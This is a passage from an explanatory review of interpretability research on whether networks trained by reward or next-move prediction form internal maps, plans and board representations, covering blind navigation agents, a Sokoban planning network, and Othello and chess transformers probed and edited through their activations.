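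The memory was just as useful for the return journey from the goal to the start. The second agent also left the first agent's route. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, points on the second agent's route were on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's, and 0.55 metres on the return. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about places the first agent never visited. But these distances are small for an agent 20 centimetres wide, and could come largely from cutting corners.

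In a harder version, the second agent also had no access to its position or heading, only to the memory and its own last action. It could still complete many journeys of up to five metres.

In Brooks's terms, the second agent is a very capable observer. These experiments show what another network can learn to extract from the memory, but not that the first agent used the same information in the same way.

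### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to recover a floor plan from the memory directly:

1. They ran the trained agent in the training houses and saved its memory at 30 points along each journey.
2. They trained a separate decoding network to turn each memory into a grid of 96 by 96 cells and to mark each cell as open or blocked. The decoder had no influence on the agent.
3. They restricted its predictions to places within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been.
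4. They tested it on the final memories from 5,000 journeys through houses that were new to both networks.

They scored each map by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for maps decoded from the memory of an untrained network.

The decoder was much more powerful than a linear probe, and it could learn what houses usually look like. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory alone isn't enough to predict unvisited places. The untrained network is a good control for the decoder's power, but it may keep a worse record of where the agent has been. A stricter control would give the decoder the complete list of the agent's positions.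 If the decoder drew equally good maps from that list, the memory might hold only the agent's route, and the decoder might be adding the walls.

### What the agent forgets

The agent's memory records some parts of its route more accurately than others. Wijmans and colleagues trained further decoders to recover the agent's earlier positions. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was one metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders trained on memories from the wrong journeys. The errors were larger for excursions, where the agent had wandered off and come back in a rough loop. The researchers labelled 216 journeys by hand and found at least one excursion in 62% of them. The average excursion took 101 steps.

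Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the maps depend on the task, and that the agent keeps what helps it reach the current goal and discards much of the rest. This partly explains the second agent's shortcuts, since it is unlikely to repeat a detour that is missing from its memory. It also makes the memory less like an ordinary floor plan, which would show a dead end regardless of the current goal and so would still help if the next goal were there.

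### Shortcuts without a map

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most biologists are stricter and agree that a cognitive map must at least place several locations in a single coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two of them. Researchers widely accept that mammals have such maps but still dispute whether insects do, as Dhein (2023) recounts. Much of the dispute is about whether shortcuts are evidence of a map.

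*No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) presents a simulated insect that takes new shortcuts without such a map. The insect has a path integrator, a stored vector from the nest to each food site, and, for each landmark, a separate memory that gives a direction to walk in. These memories compete to control the insect's movement, but they cannot exchange information.

Suppose food site A is 30 metres east of the nest and site B is 40 metres north of it. In coordinates, A = (30, 0) and B = (0, 40). The insect walks to A and finds no food, so its motivation switches to B. Its path integrator now reads (30, 0), because that is how far it has walked. It subtracts this from the stored vector for B:

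(0, 40) − (30, 0) = (−30, 40)

The result points straight from A to B, along a line the insect has never walked. The insect used only its memory of B and its running total, which equalled A's position because the insect had just walked there. No part of the network compared the two food sites.

Cruse and Wehner proposed an experiment to distinguish this insect from one with a map. A researcher catches the insect as it leaves the nest and carries it to A, so its path integrator is still at zero. An insect without a map should then walk 40 metres north and end up 30 metres east of B, while one with a map should recognize A and head directly for B.

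Later work has strengthened the case that path integration can produce shortcuts. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, bees that had to leave the hive through an angled tunnel turned towards the feeder's expected location as soon as they came out, with no landmark to guide them. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes a robot that uses path integration to teach itself to recognise the direction of home from what it sees, and then flies home by sight. By contrast, Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees link their memories of the landscape into a network of geographically defined places.

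A middle position is that bees might combine several learned vectors into a decentralized "vector map", as Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*. They carried bumblebees from the hive entrance to a feeder, so the bees had no outward walk to add up. The bees still set off along vectors they had learned earlier, and they could store more than one at a time. That bees combine these vectors is still a hypothesis, but a bee that could do so would pass Cruse and Wehner's test without having a single map of the area.

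### Which experiment would separate the two?

Cruse and Wehner's test does not work on the blind agents. If the simulator moves an agent to A and updates its position, the agent can find the direction of B by subtracting one input from another. If the simulator does not update the position, the agent cannot recognize A. The agent needs memory to know where walls and openings are, so a test has to target that knowledge.

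The rival explanation would be that the agent combines the position it is given with many separate local memories, such as "blocked here, turn left". The return journeys count against the simplest version of this. Cruse and Wehner's network switches off its outbound landmark memories on the way back, whereas the blind agent's memory worked equally well in both directions. But a list of obstacles, or a route with the loops removed, would also work both ways.

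A better test would require the agent to combine what it learned on two trips. Suppose A and B are on opposite sides of a long wall with a doorway at one end. The agent travels from the start to A, returns to the start, and goes through the doorway to B, keeping its memory throughout. The researcher then puts it at A and asks it to go to B. If the agent remembers each trip separately, it should head into the wall or return to the start to pick up the route it knows. If it has combined the trips into one map, it should go directly from A to the doorway, even though that takes it away from B at first.

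This test would need agents trained to visit several goals in one house, since existing agents clear their memory after each episode and discard details irrelevant to the current goal. It should also use the agent that formed the memory, because a second agent might learn to combine separate memories by itself. If the agent passed, researchers could edit its memory to test whether its routes share one map. If they do, moving the doorway in that memory should change the routes from both A and the start.

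### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode maps from an agent with a depth camera and got mixed results. Maps decoded from the trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than those from an untrained network's on intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives open and blocked cells equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). Their explanation is that an agent will not learn to build a map if the task has an easier solution. Brooks would have expected this, since an agent that can look at a wall has less need to remember it.

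Some agents that can see also rely on memory. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a real robot over 262 runs and decoded maps of the three-by-three-metre area around it from its memory. The robot succeeded less often when they set its whole memory to zero, so it relies on something in that memory, though not necessarily the map. They also found evidence of plans, but only over short distances.

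Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened more selectively. Their agent could see only the cells immediately around it in a ten-by-ten maze, and it kept its memory each time it returned to the start. It normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they inserted the activations associated with the best route into its memory, this fell to about 50, even if they randomized the rest of the memory. Randomizing the inserted activations removed the improvement. This is good evidence that the agent uses the information in those activations. However, Jin and Jia chose them by comparing the memory with the shapes of the agent's paths, not with the layout of the maze, so the agent may have been using a stored route rather than a map.

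Other recent studies provide weaker evidence. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), linear probes of a simulated drone's memory recovered its position and its distance from the nearest other aircraft. The probes recovered the drone's next action even more easily, as expected, since the memory directly controls that action. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) found that model-free agents searching for food in a large simulated world encoded their position, but concluded that the agents did not yet use structured maps.

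## A Sokoban agent that plans without a built-in model

Unlike most wrong turns in navigation, some mistakes in the puzzle game Sokoban are permanent, so an agent does better if it works out where a move leads before making it. The game is therefore a good test of whether a network trained only by reward can learn to plan, and whether such planning requires a learned model of the game.

### The game and the network

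The playable board is eight squares by eight and contains walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent completes the level by getting every box onto a target. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right. If a box is in the way and the square beyond is free, the agent pushes the box one square ahead. Because the agent can't pull boxes, it can never get one out of a corner, and a box against the outer wall can only slide along that wall. A badly placed box can also block a corridor that the agent still needs.

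Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. A ConvLSTM is a variant of the LSTM used in Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents, but its memory is a stack of grids, called channels, instead of a single list of numbers. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers by convolution, so the new value at a square depends mainly on the old values in the three-by-three patch around it, and the same weights apply at every square.

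The version that later researchers have studied most has three ConvLSTM layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. Each run is one tick:

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here iₜ is the network's encoding of the board at step t, s is the memory of all three layers, and f is one tick.

Guez and colleagues gave the agent no model of the game and did not train it to predict the next board. It earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels. I2A, an agent with a separate learned simulator, solved 84% in the same comparison, although its designers had reported about 90% under somewhat different conditions.

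Guez and colleagues argued that the agent plans. They defined planning by behaviour, saying that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to think. Their agent did all three, but a large collection of heuristics might do the same, so settling the question required examining the network's internals.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They set three conditions for saying that it plans:

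1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

Most definitions of planning in reinforcement learning also require an explicit model of the environment. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because it would have ruled out, by definition, planning in an agent built without one.

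The researchers guessed that the agent might store its plan square by square, so they gave each square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended. A probe that recovers the labels early in a level is therefore decoding a prediction, whereas a probe for box positions would only decode the current state of the board.

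Each probe had only 160 parameters (32 × 5), which it used to compute a score for each of the five labels from the 32 numbers that one layer stored at one square. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, which uses seven numbers to encode what each square contains. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any of the plan. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. The table gives the range of scores for the network's second layer across the four directions in which a box can move.

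| Probe reads from | One square | Three-by-three patch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.94 |
| The raw observation | 0–0.31 | 0.40–0.42 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat because an empty floor square looks the same whether or not a box will cross it. The larger patch is a fairer comparison, but a probe on the raw observation still does much worse than one on the agent's memory. Widening the patch hardly improves the probe on the agent's memory, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at the matching position in its grids.

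Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stored its plan as an ordered list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a whole layer at once to predict each of the agent's next ten actions. These probes had 64 times as many parameters, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw observation. The plan is therefore more like a set of arrows drawn on the board than a list of moves.

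Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and used arrows like these to predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

### How the plan develops

Because the probes work at every tick, Bush and colleagues could watch the arrows appear. Some routes grew from a box towards a target and others from a target back towards a box, and the network often extended several routes in the same tick. Computer scientists call searching from both ends bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

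The network also dropped routes that would not work. In one level it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the arrows changed to go around it. The network adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, and in two of the five published examples the agent kept to the longer route.

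These levels were made by hand as illustrations, so they do not show how often the network corrects itself. A more systematic test used levels with a corridor that had one box and target at the entrance and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues varied the corridor's length and made the agent stand still for up to five steps before its first move. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra steps. With a corridor of length 14, it needed three extra steps to do so. This would be expected if the network has to build a route backwards from the far end, a few squares at a time, before the route can affect the first push.

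### Steering the agent

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's memory at squares along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using randomly initialized probes.

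| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random control | Box's path | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes and 200 levels. The random controls for the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points, so some random edits also diverted the agent quite often. The trained edits were much more consistent. The agent still had to solve the level, so these edits must have redirected it without damaging its play. When the researchers only added arrows and left out the "never" edits, success fell, and it fell much further for the agent's path than for a box's path.

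Edits could also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time to think. In one experiment, they added a single arrow to the agent's memory, indicating that it would later step into the corridor. This was highly successful when they edited the second layer. The agent pushed the first box out of the way instead of onto the target, so the edit had much the same effect as extra thinking time.

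Steering was harder on standard difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planned direction of a box at its current square, and the box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. One likely reason is that they changed a single square while the rest of the memory still held the old plan.

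### The gain from extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues found that making the agent wait at the start of a level raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. The probes help explain these gains. When Bush and colleagues gave the agent five extra steps (15 ticks), the decoded plan became steadily more accurate although the board had not changed. The agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the plan representations appeared.

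Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes takes this extra time without intervention. Early in a level it may walk in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Its plans improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other episodes. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Training seems to have favoured the circling because it allows the agent more computation before a push it cannot undo.

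### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

The probes do not show how the network produces its plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the computation through the weights of the 2024 network. They examined all 96 channels in its three layers by hand and found that 59, which they called path channels, hold parts of the plan. For example, a box-right channel is active at every square from which the agent will push a box to the right, so this part of the plan can be read without a probe.

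Most of the agent's memory represents its own future moves, which it cannot observe. Only eight channels mainly represent where the targets, boxes and agent are, and the agent can see those positions at every step.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not alone explain the difference.

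The plan grows through the convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that connect each square to its neighbours. Let R(x, y) be the activation of a box-right channel at column x and row y, and let D be the same for box-down. Leaving out many details, the forward part of the update works roughly like this:

R′(x, y) = f(w·R(x − 1, y) + u·D(x, y + 1) − k·D(x, y) − b·O(x, y))

The first term continues a straight path. If the plan pushes a box right from the square on the left, the box will arrive here, and the network extends the path with another push to the right. The second term turns a corner by adding a push to the right after a box is pushed down from the square above. The weight w is larger than u, so continuing straight counts for more than turning. A mirror-image kernel extends paths backward from the targets.

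Suppose a box is at (2, 1) and a target is at (6, 1). The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first activates the channel at the two ends, columns 2 and 5. It then extends the route by one square from each end, which fills in columns 3 and 4 and completes the route.

The last two terms suppress bad routes. O marks places where a path has to stop, such as walls and targets, and makes the activation there negative. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so a path that runs into a wall loses its last few squares, and another branch can take over. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at some wall squares to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels, and removing the negative value stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of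 cases for channels that hold distant plans and 48.9% for those that hold the next ten or so moves.

The term −k·D(x, y) makes the directions compete. A box can leave a square in only one direction at a time, so strong activation for "down" suppresses "right" at the same square. Removing the connections between the two left both routes active. Only the channels for the near future compete this way. The separate long-term channels let the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

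Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers repair a failure. They had replaced the final layers, which fit only one board size, with a simple probe so that the network could play on larger boards. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but no larger, because the activation faded as the path grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. Four other networks, trained separately, developed similar channels and kernels. Twenty-one channels still have no clear meaning, and the researchers cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

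### Does it compare plans?

The evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, is weaker than the evidence for the other two. Bush and colleagues describe the process as an evaluative search, but in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

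The later work on kernels suggests that the network evaluates routes in a limited sense. It rejects those that run into obstacles or conflict with others, and activation strength decides between competing routes somewhat as an estimate of value would. But activation strength does not measure a route's length. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes in its memory, each two squares from completion. The finished routes would be 13 and 7 squares long, and the network kept the longer one. Normally it finds short routes because they connect first. Nobody has shown that it adds up the advantages and disadvantages of complete plans.

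### A memory shaped like the board

People designed the kind of memory that holds the plan, though not the plan itself. Each channel has one position for each square, so the network did not have to learn that the board is a two-dimensional grid. Convolution also builds in the facts that a push affects only nearby squares and that the rules are the same everywhere. Training had to supply the content of the channels and the weights that extend, stop and prune the paths.

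The built-in grids make a large difference. When Guez and colleagues replaced them with a flat memory, the network solved 74% of levels instead of 99%, and they found no comparable gain from extra thinking time in a flat network. The result therefore supports a narrower version of the claim that nobody has to design a model. Engineers can leave out the rules and the planning method, at least if they provide a memory suited to planning. The blind navigation agents are better evidence that spatial structure can arise by itself, because their memory is flat.

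Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory from one step to the next, and preliminary signs in a DRC agent that played a version of Pac-Man. But the ResNet also processes the board as a grid, and Pac-Man is played on one. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Other researchers have reported look-ahead in a chess network and have applied this method to driving policies.

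### A plan is not a simulator

The decoded arrows cover only what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result. They don't show what would happen if the agent moved differently, so they are not a world model in the stronger sense.

The kernels are better evidence, because they encode that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, for all four directions and every square. They also stop paths at walls. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network has "some components of a transition model", which seems right. But a full transition model would give the whole next state. After a push, the agent stands where the box was, a passage may have opened or closed, and another box may have become unreachable. A rule for extending one box's path does not include all of these changes.

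The discarded routes don't settle the matter, because at least some of them have a simpler explanation than the network rejecting pushes for their effects. In the corridor levels, the agent changed its first move when the route growing back from the far end reached the entrance. The network may only have detected that two sets of arrows conflicted at one square, without representing a sealed corridor.

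Training a probe to predict the board after an unintended push would not be enough to decide between these explanations, because the rules for a single push are so simple that the probe itself might compute the result from the current positions. A better test would require the network to compute the push's effects. Researchers could choose a legal push that the agent would almost never make and write it into the path channels without changing the board the agent sees. They would then let the network run for several ticks and read its plans for the *other* boxes. Separately, they would show it the board that would result from the push and read its plans for those boxes again.

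If the network predicts the effects of the push, the two sets of plans should largely agree. The network should route other boxes around the new obstacle, use any passage that the push opens, and abandon routes that have become impossible. Pushes that don't affect the other boxes should not change the plans for them, and random edits of the same size should not produce the same changes. The test should include pushes that make the level unsolvable, since a network that represents only good continuations would probably fail on those.

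Bush and colleagues' single-arrow edit comes close to this test, because adding one future step changed an earlier one to fit. But the added step was part of a correct solution, so the result shows that the parts of a plan constrain one another, but not whether the network can work out the consequences of a move that no good plan would contain.

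## Board states inside Othello and chess models

A sequence model trained on lists of moves never sees the board, whereas the Sokoban agent sees it at every step and does not need to remember where the boxes are. If the sequence model's activations represent the board, the model has inferred it from the moves, which is close to what Brooks did not expect connectionist networks to do.

### Othello-GPT

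Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. The discs are black on one side and white on the other, and four of them start in the centre. A player must place a new disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then flips the discs in between. Telling whether a move is legal therefore requires knowing the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since the discs were placed.

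In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. It is a transformer, the type of sequence model behind most language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each item in the sequence, and every layer adds to the numbers in each list. In Othello-GPT, each item is a move and each list has 512 numbers. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier items, and ordinary units then process each list separately. Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each.

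The network received only the names of the moves, as 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each tile that players can fill. Nothing in the input indicated that tile C4 is next to B4, that there are two players or that discs flip. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues retrained the network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and tested it on games it had never seen.

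They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, hardly better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the seventh layer, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network.

Because these probes were nonlinear, they may have computed the board themselves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. Li and colleagues also edited the board, to test whether the network uses it. They chose a tile, such as a white disc on E6, and repeatedly adjusted the activations x until the probe classified the tile as black:

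x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. If the edited board had N legal moves, the errors were the illegal moves among the network's N most likely predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 that no legal game could reach.

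The result on unreachable boards is the most impressive, because the network cannot have been recalling a similar game. But because the edits put the board directly into the activations, they show only that the second half of the network can work out legal moves from an unfamiliar board, not that the first half can work out the board from an unfamiliar kind of game.

An investigator can read the board from one layer, but editing one layer was usually not enough to change it. The next layer tended to restore the original colour, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. In a later paper on defining world models, they compare the activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from.

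### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network with the same weights. They trained the probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
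| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let r be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then c = r × t, where +1 means black. Suppose the activations encode r and t. A linear probe can only compute something of the form

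a·r + b·t + d

To identify black discs, a linear probe must give a positive output when r and t are both +1 or both −1, and a negative output when they differ. But the outputs for the two matching cases add up to 2d, and so do the outputs for the two mixed cases, so 2d would have to be both positive and negative. This rules out any linear probe, but a nonlinear probe can identify black discs because it can multiply r by t.

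The poor linear score also fits this account. About 53% of the tiles are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty tile and assigned colours to the rest at random would be about 76% accurate.

Li and colleagues reasonably concluded from their 2022 results that the representation was essentially nonlinear. A year later, it was found to be linear when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", although the network had not changed. A probe tests whether a quantity is easy to read as the experimenter describes it. A failed linear probe may mean that the network lacks the information, or only that the experimenter described it in the wrong terms. The worry about nonlinear probes was also partly justified, since this one probably did some of the computation itself, though only the conversion from "mine" to "black".

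The labels "mine" and "yours" make sense in hindsight because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and with these labels the rule for a legal move is the same for both. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads consistent with these labels, which attend only to every second move and so separate one player's moves from the other's.

The new labels made editing much simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at each layer, without repeated adjustment. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the older method. Emptying a tile left an average of 0.02 errors. Because both methods work, successful editing alone doesn't show which labels are right for the network. The argument for "mine" and "yours" is that they make the network much simpler to describe.

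Only the colours of the tiles on this board count as learned in the sense defined earlier, because they depend on the order of the moves and on what each one flipped. A linear function of the move list is enough to tell which tiles are empty, since the list shows which tile each move fills and a filled tile stays filled. In Othello-GPT, a probe could already distinguish empty tiles from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention heads of the first layer.

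### A board that the network does not always use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and edited their internal board states one layer at a time. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted move, even though linear probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there, so later edits come too late to change the move.

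Surprisingly, even the smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read most of the board from one-layer networks, but editing that representation did not change the predictions as it should have. These networks contain a board representation that they don't use, so a network can predict legal moves fairly well without relying on one.

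Large networks may also find legal moves without using the board state. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that gave the correct legal moves with the first that gave all 64 tiles correctly. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. There are few empty tiles left by then, and most of them are legal moves, so a simple rule about an empty tile's neighbours may be enough. But edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms run in parallel, only some of which use the board.

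### Local rules

None of these experiments shows how the network gets from the moves to the board. In 2024, researchers who traced individual units through Othello-GPT found many separate rules, each tied to a few particular tiles. One unit in the second layer follows a rule that we can write as:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

This rule captures part of what happens when the opponent plays at the edge of the board and flips a line of discs. An earlier unit switches the rule off if nobody has played B4 yet. The rule checks only whether the tiles are occupied, not who owns them, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result. It also works only for these tiles, so Othello-GPT needs another unit for the same pattern one row down, whereas a person who knows Othello applies one rule for flipping discs everywhere.

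The other half of the network, which turns the board into legal moves, has a similar structure. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, counting each position on the board separately. The researchers found hundreds of units that detected groups of these arrangements almost perfectly. Other units responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which helps because some moves, such as playing in a corner, cannot be legal at the start. The researchers thought the network was most likely a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not exclude a more general algorithm alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for such units.

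A collection of rules like this can amount to a model of the board, because a representation is different from the procedure that computes it. The rule about A4 changes what the activations record about three tiles, rather than choosing a move, and every later unit that depends on those tiles responds. This is why one edit can alter several predicted moves at once. Rules that went straight from past moves to next moves, with no record of the tiles in between, would not respond to edits in this way. Accordingly, the 2025 paper on automated search still describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict moves.

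The design of a transformer also makes local rules likely. A person can update a mental board after each move, in up to 60 steps for a full game. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and a layer cannot use the finished board from an earlier move, because that board becomes available only in later layers. The network has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps. Even a program with one short rule for flipping discs would become a large number of local checks if rewritten to run that way.

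Still, the lack of a general rule makes the model harder to trust, because each of a thousand separate rules can be wrong even when the others are right. A collection of separate rules is also weak evidence for a world model in the stronger sense. Nanda and colleagues could read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped, and removing that signal changed its predictions, so the network represents some effects of moves. But players had already made those moves, and none of these studies tested whether the network works out the board after a move that was only possible.

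*MetaOthello* (2026) tested whether a network can use the same representation of the board for games with different rules. It trained networks on a mix of games played by the classic rules and by altered ones. The directions that encoded the tiles were only moderately similar for the classic game and one of the variants. Even so, editing the variant's boards with the classic game's probe worked about as well as editing them with the variant's own probe. This is some evidence of a shared board representation, although both tasks consist of predicting legal moves. The result does not show whether such networks distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves, a question that comes up again with the experiments on planetary orbits.

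### Seven model families

All of these results come from small networks of one general design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help, and with fewer games it often made the models worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2%.

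Yuan and Søgaard wanted to avoid the weaknesses of probes, so they compared the models with each other. They gave two models the same games and fitted a linear function W to turn the activations of one, F₁, into those of the other, F₂:

W F₁ ≈ F₂

If the models represent games in the same way, their transformed activations should match closely. Average similarity in the reported pairs was between 69% and 97%, which the researchers consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

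That conclusion seems too strong. Yuan and Søgaard compared models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, these models still predicted an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not an accurate board. Two networks could also resemble each other because they process the same list of moves. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations, so we don't know whether any of the seven models uses a board. Their results do show that more than one design can learn to predict legal moves.

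### Editing a chess model's board

Chess is a harder test than Othello because it has six kinds of piece and rules that depend on more than the last few moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The input was the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. All 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not repeating stored games.

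Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen labelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" and fitted separate linear probes for white's moves and black's moves. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the model used this board state, Karvonen took a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The share of the model's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. It was low before the edit mostly because the model still moved that piece.

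The edits also made the probe less certain about other pieces, and 8% of moves were still illegal on the edited board. Even so, the rise in legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% is hard to explain unless the model uses something very close to the decoded board.

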